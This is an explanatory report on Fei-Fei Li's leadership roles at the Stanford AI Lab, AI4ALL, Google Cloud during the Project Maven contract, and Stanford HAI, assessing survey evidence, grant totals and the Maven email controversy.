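# Fei-Fei Li's leadership posts before World Labs: the Stanford AI Lab, AI4ALL, Google Cloud, Stanford HAI and the national AI research task force

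## Li's rise at Stanford, the AI Lab and the founding of AI4ALL

Fei-Fei Li (born in Beijing in 1976) is an American computer scientist at Stanford University who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that interprets images. She is best known for ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million pictures in about 22,000 categories. She began building it at Princeton in 2007, although colleagues thought the scale impractical. Workers on Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk labelled the pictures, and Li's team ran an international contest using the data from 2010 to 2017. The contest did much to turn researchers towards deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns from examples, and it gave Li a reputation well beyond computer vision.

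The university and Google dates below follow Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li*, her profile page at the institute she helped to found:

- 2005–2009: faculty posts at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and then Princeton
- 2009: assistant professor at Stanford, with tenure from 2012 and a full professorship from 2018
- 2013–2018: director of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL)
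- 2015 and 2017: co-founder of the summer school SAILORS and of AI4ALL, the charity that grew from it
- January 2017–September 2018: vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, on sabbatical from Stanford
- From 2019: founding co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI)
- 2021–2023: member of the federal task force on a National AI Research Resource

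In 2024 Li co-founded World Labs, which makes AI models of three-dimensional environments. The chipmaker AMD completed its $8.2 billion purchase of the company in November 2026 and hired Li as executive vice president and chief scientist, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

### Directing the Stanford AI Lab

SAIL, which the computer scientist John McCarthy founded in 1963, is a community of professors who run their own research groups. Professors at American research universities generally choose their own problems and win their own grants, and academic departments appoint and promote them. A lab director can speak for the group, seek sponsors, start common programmes and support younger colleagues, but has little power to tell a professor what to study. Carlos Guestrin, who took over the lab in 2025, described the job similarly in Stanford HAI's *Carlos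 Guestrin to Lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025), as supporting students, staff and junior faculty, getting the group's ideas out into the world, and acting as its shepherd. He was speaking twelve years after Li's appointment, so his description is only indirect evidence of what the job involved during her term.

The clearest addition to the lab during Li's years was the SAIL-Toyota Center for AI Research, which Toyota funded. In September 2015 the carmaker pledged $25 million for AI research at Stanford, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford opens new AI and automated driving research center* (2015). Li became the centre's director while running the lab. Its early work was on AI-assisted driving, which Li called a good platform for "human-centric artificial intelligence research" in Stanford News' *Stanford, Toyota to collaborate on AI research effort*. This was an early use of the idea on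 which she and others later built Stanford HAI.

It is unclear who handled the lab's daily business during Li's time at Google, which overlapped with roughly the last twenty months of her directorship. Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2025) names her successor, Christopher Manning, a specialist in natural language processing, but no acting director. Stanford's 2025 announcements also give no staff numbers or budgets for 2013 and 2018, so they don't show how much the lab grew under Li. Duong (2025), in *Carlos Guestrin named as new Director of the Stanford AI Lab!*, wrote of "enormous growth", but was describing Manning's years, 2018 to 2025. When Guestrin was appointed, SAIL became a joint laboratory of the Computer Science Department and Stanford HAI, which Li helped to start.

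### SAILORS and the founding of AI4ALL

The best-documented work of Li's directorship is a summer school that began as an idea of Olga Russakovsky, then one of her PhD students. According to AI4ALL, Russakovsky came to Li in early 2015 with an idea for opening the field to people it was missing. EdTech Magazine's *Stanford University’s Artificial Intelligence Summer Camp Expands the World of Computer Science* (2016) puts the origin a year earlier, when Russakovsky wanted to have an effect other than by writing another research paper. Li, Russakovsky and Rick Sommer, who ran Stanford's programmes for school pupils, opened the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's Outreach Summer (SAILORS) in the summer of 2015. It was a free two-week day camp for girls about to enter tenth grade (aged around 15) and drew 213 applications for 24 places.

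*Towards More Gender Diversity in CS through an Artificial Intelligence Summer Program* (Vachovsky, Wu and colleagues, 2016), co-written with Russakovsky, Sommer and Li, describes how the programme was taught. Women had earned only 17.6% of American bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 2011, and the organisers drew three causes from earlier research: girls met the technical ideas too late, had a narrow picture of what computer scientists do, and lacked supportive teachers and female peers. The timetable was designed to address all three. Mornings began with breakfast with a professor, who then lectured for an hour on current research and its uses. Graduate students next set exercises on one technical idea from the lecture. The programme also included sessions on teamwork, time management and responding to slights, and panels of women who worked in AI and in industry.

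The girls spent two hours a day in groups of six on a research project, writing Python code under two graduate students. All four projects had a humanitarian purpose. One group tried to detect whether doctors clean their hands before entering a hospital room. The girls recorded a video, labelled each frame by whether someone had used the sanitiser dispenser, and wrote a program to detect this by separating movement from the background. They then wrote a linear classifier, a simple model that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature, and it did much better. Another group sorted tweets from Hurricane Sandy to find requests for food. A third used gene data to tell tumours from healthy tissue, and the fourth programmed small robot cars to follow lines and find the shortest route.

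Russakovsky thought the camp also helped the lab. She told EdTech Magazine that faculty and students at SAIL had little to do with one another, and that the camp was something "the entire department rallies behind". More than 40 graduate students and professors volunteered in the first year.

The summer school began to expand beyond Stanford when Rab Govil, a technology entrepreneur whose daughter attended in 2016, offered money and his experience of building companies. He joined Li, Russakovsky and Sommer as a founding board member of a national non-profit, AI4ALL. Melinda French Gates, through her company Pivotal Ventures, and Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, provided its early funding in 2017. That year Tess Posner became chief executive and the University of California, Berkeley opened a programme. Four more universities followed in 2018, when the summer schools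 taught 150 pupils in total, and by 2020 there were 16 sites.

### The argument about who makes AI

Li's case for this work starts from the premise that AI has no fixed direction. THE Journal's *Stanford Hosts AI Camp for High School Girls* (2016) reported that on the first day of that year's camp, she told the girls AI might turn into the "Terminator next door" or take a more humane course, depending on the people doing the research. Four years later, in Stanford HAI's *AI4ALL* (2020), she concluded that if the technology is to reflect "who we are", its creators must too. She added that full representation would help people recognise where AI needs guard rails.

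In The Stanford Daily's *Artificial intelligence camp bridges STEM gender gap* (2016), Li hypothesized that a "humanistic mission statement" would attract more diverse students, who would then bring their values and perspectives to the technology. Framing this as a hypothesis makes it easier to test, but the claims about recruitment and products need separate evidence.

On recruitment, Vachovsky and colleagues surveyed all 24 girls before and after the first camp. The girls answered on a scale from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The p-value is the probability of seeing an average change at least as large as the one observed if there were no real change.

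| Question, in brief | Mean before | Mean after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to have a career in AI | 3.50 | 4.08 | 0.0002 |
| Knows girls she can comfortably ask for help in computer science | 3.08 | 3.92 | 0.001 |
| Likely to study AI | 3.79 | 4.25 | 0.002 |
| Can succeed in AI | 4.17 | 4.50 | 0.002 |
| Likely to major in computer science | 4.29 | 4.58 | 0.005 |
| Wants to learn more about AI and do research in it | 4.71 | 4.75 | 0.664 |
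| Wants to do research in computer science | 4.50 | 4.50 | 1.000 |

Eight of the ten comparisons showed a statistically significant rise after a correction for multiple tests. The girls also improved significantly on three of five technical questions. Their interest in AI hardly changed, probably because it was already very high. The organisers had picked enthusiasts with high grades, all of whom had already done some computing.

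The gains in confidence and friendships are believable after two such weeks. But the study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the teaching from the girls' good mood on the last day of camp or their wish to please people who had been kind to them. Vachovsky and colleagues acknowledged that the survey was not anonymous and that staff had discussed some of the programme's goals with the students. With nearly nine applicants for each place, the programme could have held a lottery among the well-qualified ones to create a fair comparison group. Researchers could then also have checked, years later, whether the girls who got in were more likely to end up in AI than those who did not.

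The 2015 SAILORS camp made future AI developers more representative of the population by sex, but its students were otherwise a narrow group. About three-quarters of applicants and most of those admitted were Asian, and all but two of the students came from California. The organisers wrote that they had failed to reach low-income, African American or Latino students.

The claim about products is much harder to test, and the SAILORS survey does not address it. The girls' tools for hospitals and disaster relief are not evidence for it either, because the instructors had chosen those topics in advance. A proper test would compare what differently composed teams build when they have the same training, brief and authority over the result. The closest AI4ALL's later material comes to this is a story in *From Access to Advancement* (2026), the charity's report for July 2024 to December 2025. Fernando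 Peralta Castro, a computer science student, worked in a team that wanted to detect Parkinson's disease from changes in the voice, and the team spent longer than others looking for training data that covered a varied group of people. That design decision has consequences for patients. However, Peralta Castro credited the programme with making students ask whose data a model had been trained on, and a homogeneous class with the same teacher might have learned to ask that too.

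Recruitment alone may not change much. New engineers seldom decide what a company builds or when it ships, and years of the same training and incentives may leave colleagues of different backgrounds thinking alike. Li and Posner acknowledged in *Nature* that no single mechanism would suffice, and listed power within universities, the culture among researchers and the gatekeeping of publications among the things that had to change. Li's argument for fair access is strong, because opening a well-paid and influential profession to more people is worthwhile even if it has no effect on products. Her prediction that it would also change the technology is plausible, but AI4ALL's evidence does not prove it.

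### People reached and careers changed

AI4ALL's own totals mostly count people who had some contact with its programmes or materials. Its older history gives "over 10,000 people" by December 2022, while its report published in 2026 gives more than 8,000 students since the founding. A cumulative total cannot fall, so the two figures must count different things; the older one may well include teachers or pupils who encountered the material indirectly. More than 4,500 teachers and students have used AI4ALL's free school curriculum, according to *Our Story*. Only about 500 people nationwide had attended a summer programme by September 2020, 134 of them at Stanford.

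It is less clear what became of those 500. Stanford HAI reported in 2020 that 85% of graduates had declared, or meant to declare, a major in computer science. That figure is less remarkable given that the first SAILORS class rated its likelihood of choosing that major at 4.29 out of 5 before the camp began. Some graduates' careers do trace back to the programme. Aarzu Gupta, who attended at Stanford in 2017 and is now a machine learning engineer at Apple, doubts that she would be there without it. The founders were cautious. Li told The Stanford Daily in 2016 that she "wouldn't call it a success yet", and Sommer said in the same newspaper's *Stanford’s AI4ALL program mentors new generation of diverse leaders in artificial intelligence* (2021) that the alumni were still too young for any effect on the AI workforce to have appeared.

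AI4ALL has since shifted its focus to college students, whose careers it can observe sooner. In late 2022 it suspended its high-school programmes to concentrate on getting these students into internships, a step that its older history links to the economic downturn. Stanford's lab continued to run its own summer course under the AI4ALL name, by then online and three weeks long. The latest session listed on Stanford AI Lab's *Stanford AI4ALL* page is from 2024. The charity's main programme is now Ignite, a free online course launched in 2024 in which undergraduates complete an AI project with a mentor and prepare for job interviews. The change gives up part of the original plan, which was to reach girls before they drifted away from computing, because students who apply to Ignite have usually stayed in the field.

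AI4ALL received 3,092 applications between July 2024 and December 2025 and accepted 1,504. Of the students it served, 59% were women or non-binary, 55% were Black, Latino or Indigenous, and 71% received financial aid for college, so the intake is much broader than in 2015. Only 38.3% of students finished their project in autumn 2024. After changes to the first weeks of the course, 72.9% finished in summer 2025.

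Of 233 Ignite alumni who answered a survey, 152 (65%) had obtained an internship after the programme. AI4ALL gives no response rate, and alumni who had found internships may have been more likely to reply. Among the Black, Latina and Indigenous women and non-binary respondents, whom the charity aims to help, 49% had found internships, compared with 81% of respondents outside its target groups. The rates for all groups were between 12 and 22 percentage points higher than in 2024. AI4ALL also states that its graduates "get hired at 2x national rate", but it compares the 68% of polled alumni who had found a technology internship or a full-time role with the 30% of recent American graduates, in all subjects, who had found jobs in their own field. An internship during college is not equivalent to a job after it, and neither figure shows what the same students would have achieved without Ignite.

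Li, a co-founder of AI4ALL, now sits on its board. Her Stanford HAI profile still lists her as the charity's chairperson, but AI4ALL's 2026 report lists Russakovsky, now a professor at Princeton, as chair and Li as a member. Bo Young Lee, formerly Uber's first chief diversity and inclusion officer, has run the charity since October 2025. Google's philanthropic arm gave it $2 million that year.

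## Google Cloud and the Project Maven contract, 2017–2018

Li spent her 21-month sabbatical from Stanford as chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, the division of Google that rents computing power and software to other organisations. In *Pins and Needles in D.C*, the opening chapter of her memoir *The Worlds I See* (Macmillan, 2023), Li calls Google her first employer outside academia since her family's dry-cleaning shop. Hempel (2018) writes in *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity* that Li wanted to learn how industry worked and whether customers eager for new tools would change her own research.

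The post gave Li influence over research and products and made her one of the division's best-known spokespeople, but she was not in charge of sales. Diane Greene, the division's chief executive, oversaw its contracts with the Pentagon.

### Democratizing AI

Google Cloud's slogan for its AI business in 2017 was "democratizing AI", which meant selling machine learning to organisations that could not hire specialists in it. The best example is Cloud AutoML, which Google launched in January 2018. Previously, a retailer that wanted software to sort photographs of clothes would have needed engineers to choose, train and tune a neural network. With AutoML, the retailer uploaded labelled photographs. Google's software adapted a network already trained on a large general collection of pictures to the new labels, and searched automatically for a design that worked well. The retailer could then get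 labels for new photographs without writing any code, though its staff still had to label the original examples correctly and decide which mistakes mattered.

Li led the launch of these tools. In an interview about her memoir for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she recalled a Japanese farmer who sorted cucumbers with object-recognition software, and insurers that used AI to assess damage. The tools democratized AI in a limited sense, because more people could use it but customers gained no say in how Google developed it or who else Google sold it to.

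Google also opened an AI research centre in China in December 2017, and Li led it, according to Caltech's introduction to an interview with her. Google had withdrawn its search engine from mainland China in 2010, but it wanted to recruit from the country's many AI researchers. At the opening, Li argued that the science of AI and its benefits have no borders. By then her division was also working for the US military.

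### What Google built for Project Maven

Military drones record far more video than analysts can watch. Project Maven aimed to have software search it first. According to Lawfare, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran the project from 2017 until late 2021. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes an internal Google timeline that listed the initial tasks as detection, classification and limited tracking. Detection locates an object in a frame, classification assigns it to a type, such as a building, and tracking follows it from frame to frame. Air Force analysts then used the labels to decide what to examine more closely.

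Google staff visited Beale Air Force Base in California on 27 October 2017 to meet the analysts who were to start testing the software in June 2018. The timeline also recorded that the team was considering "more challenging use-cases" at the military's request. It is unclear how far the team pursued them. The Pentagon said publicly that it needed to detect 38 classes of object, but a year after the contract came to light The Intercept was still trying to find out what they were and how often the software made mistakes.

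Google described the work as non-offensive and said it was intended mainly to save lives. The software did not fire weapons or choose targets. But an analyst could use its label on a vehicle either to direct a strike or to keep one away from civilians, and Google's customer would decide which. Much of the later argument was about whether a company that supplies such labels is helping to build a weapon.

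### The September 2017 emails

In September 2017 members of Google's defence sales team discussed the new deal by email with Li and communications staff. Aileen Black of the sales team wrote that Google had no direct contract with the Pentagon because it worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, and that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. She said the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without the company's approval, but she expected the news to come out eventually and suggested releasing it "on our terms".

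Li advised the group to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" in any announcement. She called weaponized AI one of the most sensitive topics in the field and said it would be "red meat to the media to find all ways to damage Google". She mentioned Elon Musk's recent comment that AI could cause a third world war, and said she did not know what would happen if journalists took up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". Google Cloud had spent 2017 promoting the democratization of AI, and she and Greene had been presenting its business products as "Humanistic AI". She urged her colleagues to be "super careful to protect these very positive images".

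The emails also contain sums of money that do not match what Greene later told the staff:

| Sum | Who gave it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Greene, at a staff meeting in 2018 | Google's Maven contract |
| $15 million | Black, September 2017 | Google's share over the next 18 months |
| $25–30 million | Black, September 2017 | The total deal |
| $250 million a year | Black, September 2017 | Budgeted spending as the programme grew |

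WinBuzzer (2018) wrongly attributed to Li a sentence that Black wrote about the total deal and Google's $15 million. The Intercept took the $250 million as revenue that Google expected, but Black wrote only that spending "is budgeted" at that level as the programme grew, which could mean the budget for all of Maven's suppliers. The $9 million and the $15 million might also refer to different parts or periods of the work. Even so, when Greene gave assurances that the contract was "only" $9 million, she left out why the sales team valued it. Black linked Maven to the Pentagon's wider move to cloud computing, apparently meaning a contract worth $10 billion over ten years, and described the fast-tracking of Google's security certification as "priceless".

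### The staff revolt and Google's withdrawal

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018, the same month Li published an op-ed on human-centered AI. By mid-April, Fortune reported, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. They also wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Greene told a staff meeting that she was sorry the company had signed the contract before it had ethical principles for such work, and promised to take on nothing similar until it did. More than 4,000 people eventually signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned. Academics also wrote to Google urging it to withdraw, according to Business Insider.

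The New York Times and The Intercept published extracts from the September emails on 30 and 31 May. On 1 June Google announced that it would let the contract expire in March 2019. The leaks may have hastened the decision, but the protest was already almost three months old and Greene had promised new rules in April.

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June. They ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but allowed other military work. Li was one of the scientists and executives who wrote them. She told Hempel that she had been preparing to return to Stanford but thought it important to see the principles through. The day they came out, she said, was one of her happiest of the year. She admitted that they might not be perfect, and compared them to the American Constitution, which Benjamin Franklin had supported despite its faults. She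 also persuaded Google Cloud to take on Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, as a consulting ethicist.

The principles met the staff's demand only in part. The employees had asked Google to stay out of all warfare technology, but the weapons clause covered only technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help others to do so. Software that labels objects for an analyst might or might not fall under that clause. Shortly before the contract ended, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud service. The Intercept (2019), which obtained his email, reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier. Later that year, employees told The Intercept (2019) that the company's venture fund, Gradient Ventures, appeared to be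 avoiding the promised vetting by backing start-ups that worked on drones for the army and the police.

### Concealment or publicity advice

Li's emails damaged her standing because she was known for urging the field to think about its effects on people. Current and former employees told Business Insider (*Google's rock star chief scientist for AI is under fire*, 2018) that she appeared complicit in the deal and more worried about Google's image than about the ethics of the work. On this reading, Li supported a military AI project and tried to hide what it was. The published extracts give this reading considerable support. In them, Li backs the deal, and her objections are all about how it would look. She mentions even "Humanistic AI" as an image to protect rather than a standard for judging the contract.

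Li's explanation depends on what she thought the software was. In a statement to The New York Times at the time, she called it "deeply against my principles" to join any project "that I think is to weaponize AI". That wording makes her own judgement of the project the test. She told Hempel that before the outcry she had considered the Maven technology "fairly innocuous". If so, the emails were publicity advice about work she considered harmless, and she correctly predicted that journalists would describe it as a weapon.

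This explanation is plausible and would clear Li of hypocrisy about weapons, but even if she thought the project harmless, she was recommending that Google mislead people about it. The military was buying image recognition, so an announcement with no "mention or implication of AI" would have hidden the main fact about the contract from the public and from most of Google's staff. Her fear of a story about secret AI weapons was also a poor reason for more secrecy. Black gave better advice when she suggested that Google itself disclose the deal, although her motive was commercial and she too wanted to control the story.

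Li's judgement that the technology was innocuous fits object recognition in general better than it fits this contract. Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher who helped to organise the protest, argued that once the military had the technology, Google could not confine it to harmless uses. The timeline's mention of harder tasks gives her argument some support, as does the secrecy of military work, which makes it hard for a supplier to check how its product is used. Taken without limit, however, her argument would also rule out selling the Pentagon email or data storage. It would be more defensible to judge a product by how closely it is fitted to military operations. Google's work on Maven was closely fitted to them, since the company was adapting its software to drone footage with the help of the analysts who would use it.

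It is unclear from the emails whether Li had any say in the contract. In the published extracts, she discusses how to announce a deal that Google had recently made. Business Insider could not establish whether she had helped to win it, but noted that she was certainly not the final decision-maker. Hempel wrote that she had not been directly involved. Outsiders also cannot tell whether she raised ethical doubts in a meeting or in a message that was not leaked. In response to a request from The Intercept, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages about Google's part in Maven but withheld them all, saying they contained "critical infrastructure security information".

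It is also unclear how much the affair contributed to Li's departure. BusinessLive's *Fei-Fei Li, Google's AI maven, returns to academia* (2018) reported that she was leaving "after controversy" and that Andrew Moore, a computer science dean at Carnegie Mellon University, would become head of AI at Google Cloud. But her leave from Stanford was due to end in the second half of 2018 regardless, and she told Hempel that she did not want to forfeit her professorship. The planned return is enough to explain her leaving. Business Insider had thought she might stay on as an adviser, and the controversy may have made that less appealing.

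In her later accounts, Li treats Maven mainly as a symbol of broader concerns about technology. She told Hempel that the uproar "wasn't exactly what the thing is" and that the project had become a "convergence point" for worries about the power of AI and the responsibility of Silicon Valley. A Publishers Weekly review, reproduced by LibraryAware, cites a passage in her memoir where she feels "awkward" trying to reconcile her Google colleagues' "good intentions" with her fear of "digital authoritarianism". In the McKinsey interview, she spoke of the "messiness" of 2017 and 2018 and said that technologists shared a responsibility for matters in which they had no training, such as ethics and regulation. Maven probably did become a symbol, as she says, but many of the employees who protested objected specifically that their work might help the military kill people.

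### Google and Li on military AI since 2018

Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the agreement includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts said this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. According to Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Google had worked on particular tasks for particular analysts under Maven, but under the new agreement it was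 supplying a general-purpose model with far less control over its use. This makes Whittaker's objection harder to answer than it was in 2018.

Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the military deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand, according to a Google DeepMind researcher. Another researcher there, who wrote *Why I left Google DeepMind*, first campaigned against Google's cloud sales to immigration and security agencies, then tried to stop the deal. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the armed forces.

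Google's employees were in a weaker position than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had reduced their bargaining power and that the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network they had used to organise. Google could also point out that its competitors OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. When the AI company Anthropic refused such terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

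Li returned to the subject that autumn, soon after she joined the chipmaker AMD. In a podcast interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which Fortune previewed on 29 November 2026, she said it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that any tool would stay out of military use. People had fought with stones, fire, gunpowder and aeroplanes, and she believed they would fight with AI. Isaacson asked which was more dangerous, military use of AI or tech companies refusing to serve national security. Li called it a "very, very nuanced topic" without "a singular answer". Sometimes AI was necessary "to defend peace", she said, and sometimes people had to control it to avoid needless harm.

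These remarks do not contradict Li's 2018 statement, though Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, treats them as a shift. In 2018 Li said what she would refuse to work on, while in 2026 she predicted what armies would do and declined to say what technology companies should do. She had also listed weaponization among the "very urgent" risks of AI in the McKinsey interview, so her concern about it did not end with the Google affair.

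Her emphasis still changed. In 2018 she spoke of weaponized AI only as something to avoid, but by 2026 she allowed that military AI might sometimes be needed for defence. That position is reasonable, and Lawfare's review of a history of Maven credits the programme with helping to defend Ukraine. Her historical argument is weaker, because the fact that a technology will reach the battlefield does not settle which uses to permit or which contracts a company should accept. Armies also used poison gas, and most governments later agreed to ban it. Her answers also leave unclear whether she would now regard a project like Maven as weaponizing AI.

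## Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI

Six months after leaving Google, Li opened Stanford HAI with the philosopher John Etchemendy as her co-director. The institute gives research grants to professors across the university, teaches officials and executives about AI, and publishes a yearly statistical report on the field. Li had described the idea behind it in March 2018, while she was still at Google.

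### The idea of human-centered AI

In *How to Make A.I. That’s Good for People* (2018), an op-ed for The New York Times, Li worried that enthusiasm for AI was keeping people from facing its effects on society. Google reprinted the piece on its company blog, so it also served as publicity for the business whose Pentagon contract came to light that month. Li gave human-centered AI three goals, and each would make demands on a research project:

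- AI should reflect more of the depth of human intelligence. A captioning program in Li's lab described one photograph as "a man riding a horse" but missed that both were bronze sculptures. A team with this goal would need to test whether its system grasps context as well as naming objects, probably with help from psychologists or cognitive scientists.
- AI should enhance people rather than replace them. Li suggested that software could keep track of mundane tasks during surgery and guard against fatigue while the surgeon concentrated on work that needs dexterity. A team would have to decide which parts of a job to leave to people, then measure how well person and machine perform together.
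- Concern for AI's effect on people should guide its development at each step. Li named job losses, bias, privacy and the international race over AI. A team would have to study such effects while it could still change the design, so it would need economists or lawyers, for example, from the start.

Li later set a stricter standard in an interview for New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics* (2019), saying the field should put "just as much effort and resources" into understanding AI's impact on people as into improving the technology. Few AI projects divide their budgets equally between the two, and the institute's published accounts do not list them separately.

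Picciano (2018), in *Fei-Fei Li: The Case for Human Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replied to the op-ed on the day it appeared. He quoted Joseph Aoun, president of Northeastern University, who had written that technology will replace workers wherever it can because the market economy rewards employers for adopting it. The objection is serious because a care home that installs sensors to check drug doses, another of Li's examples, could employ fewer carers instead of giving each one more time with residents. Li accepted in the New America interview that jobs would shift. Her answer was to spend far more on technology that works with people. A university can do that, and may produce tools that companies would have neglected, but it cannot decide how employers use them.

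It is hard to find an AI project that the term "human-centered" rules out. Etchemendy wrote in Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019) that the institute funded applications of AI only if their purpose, "directly or indirectly", was to make people's lives better. The word "indirectly" makes this condition very broad. According to Stanford HAI's annual report for 2024–25, its programme for corporate partners supported the paper *Attention Factors for Statistical Arbitrage*. Statistical arbitrage means trading on temporary gaps between the prices of related securities. One could argue that such trading eventually helps savers by making prices more accurate, but similar reasoning would justify almost any profitable use of AI.

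The term "human-centered AI" is more useful as a set of questions to ask about every project than as a limit on topics. James Landay, the institute's current director, seems to use it that way. Seven years after the institute adopted the term in its name, Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) describes him as "now working to define" what it means in practice. He wants researchers to consider the effects on users, communities and society from the start of a project through the maintenance of the finished product.

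### The founding of the institute

Li and Etchemendy describe the institute's founding in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019). In the summer of 2016 Etchemendy, then Stanford's provost (its chief academic officer), was buying the house behind Li's. Standing in her driveway, Li reminded him that he had encouraged humanities scholars to use technology, and said it was time to bring the humanities and social thinking into technology too. She worried that nearly everyone building AI had studied mathematics, computer science or engineering.

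Li kept working on the plan during her sabbatical at Google. In 2017 she discussed it with Stanford's new president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, and recruited two fellow computer scientists, Christopher Manning and Landay, who studies how people use computers. Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year and agreed to direct the institute with her. Stanford HAI counts Li, Landay, Manning and Etchemendy as its founders.

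Li and Etchemendy announced the project on 18 October 2018 in *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (Stanford HAI, 2018). They argued that it belonged at a university because academics can explore questions that promise no commercial product, and gave the Large Hadron Collider as an example of what such freedom makes possible. Five years after the launch, Etchemendy drew on particle physics again, but with less confidence in universities. "The science has outgrown the university model of research," he said in an anniversary article (Stanford HAI, 2024). He called for a shared laboratory, with money from government and philanthropy, where academics could study the largest models.

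The institute opened on 18 March 2019 before an audience of more than 900. Bill Gates spoke, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave the closing address. About 200 professors had agreed to give the institute some of their time, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019), and it had already supported roughly 50 research teams. One team used an algorithm to decide where refugees should settle.

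### Grants, training and the AI Index

As head of the Stanford AI Lab, Li had little power over what other professors studied, but at Stanford HAI she and her co-directors had money to offer them. Stanford HAI's *Support HAI* describes unrestricted gifts as essential to the directors' ability to respond to new opportunities. Professors remain in their own departments and apply for grants, so the directors can encourage particular kinds of research without ordering anyone to do it.

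Seed grants pay for early work in any of Stanford's seven schools. Dora Demszky, who studies education data, and her colleagues used one of these grants to develop Coteach, an AI tool that adds warm-up exercises, practice questions and worked examples to standard middle-school mathematics courses. Coteach won a 2024 competition for educational tools that drew 1,900 entries, and the Gates Foundation gave the team another $400,000. The tool fits Li's idea of enhancing people because the teacher still teaches the class, but the prize does not show that pupils learn more.

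Larger awards go to teams from several disciplines and are named after the donors Michelle Yee and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Seven teams shared $3.5 million from these awards in November 2026. The institute also supports graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and sends students to work on technology policy in Washington. Two of its research centres have become prominent. The Digital Economy Lab, which opened in 2020, studies AI's effects on jobs and productivity. The Center for Research on Foundation Models, which opened in 2021, tests large AI models and grades their developers on how much they disclose.

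The AI Index began in 2017, before the institute was founded. Its annual report gathers figures on research, technical performance, investment, laws and public opinion so that people outside the field can see how fast AI is changing. By September 2025, readers had downloaded that year's edition 114,497 times, and 440 news stories covered it in its first week.

The institute also runs a three-day course on AI for congressional staff, who draft laws and brief the members who vote on them. Li and Etchemendy planned the first course for summer 2019, but Stanford HAI's timeline dates the launch to 2022. In the latest course described in the annual report, 43 professors and other scholars taught 25 staff members.

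Companies can join an affiliates programme, which opened in 2022 with the consulting firm Accenture as its first member. Their employees attend courses, work with professors and come to campus as visiting scholars. By March 2024 the programme had provided $10 million in research grants and $9 million in cloud computing credits. Landay said the programme let academics learn about companies' actual problems and gave the institute a chance to influence how those companies build AI.

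### What the grant totals measure

In its first five years, to March 2024, Stanford HAI put more than $40 million into research and supported over 300 Stanford scholars. By May 2026 it had given $60 million in grants and had a network of more than 400 scholars. The two counts of scholars may not be comparable, because the network may include people who never received a grant.

These totals show that the institute could raise money and that many professors wanted to take part, but not whether the grants changed what anyone built or whether the work would have gone ahead with other funding. Stanford HAI could find out more by comparing projects that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. If the idea of human-centered AI makes a difference, the winners should have changed a design after studying its effects on people more often than the others did.

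The accounts also show that seed grants fell slightly, from $2.5 million in 2020 to $2.3 million in 2024–25, while the institute's spending rose from $9.8 million, according to Stanford HAI (2021), to $34.5 million. In 2024–25, research accounted for 36.5% of spending and operations for 30.5%.

### The first faculty list

At the launch Li said that "the creators of AI need to represent humanity". Three days later Chad Loder, a cybersecurity executive, noticed that none of the more than 100 faculty members listed on the institute's website was Black. After a reporter asked Stanford about this, the institute added Juliana Bidadanure, a philosopher who had spoken at the launch, to the list, according to Gizmodo's *Stanford’s New Institute to Ensure AI Is ‘Representative of Humanity’*. Gizmodo counted 72 white men among 114 people, or 63%. Quartz's *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently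 showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems* put the initial total at 121, of whom more than 100 appeared to be white and most were male. Quartz judged race by appearance, and the list covered only some of the 200 professors who had signed up, but the imbalance was too large for these limitations to explain.

The institute replied that it was "not where we should be". It said that it was recruiting 20 new faculty members, that 30% of its leadership team were women, and that the long-term answer included bringing more students into the field through programmes such as AI4ALL. This reasonably explains part of the problem, since an institute that draws on existing professors reflects decades of hiring. It does not explain why the founders published such a list after planning for more than two years and making diversity part of their case.

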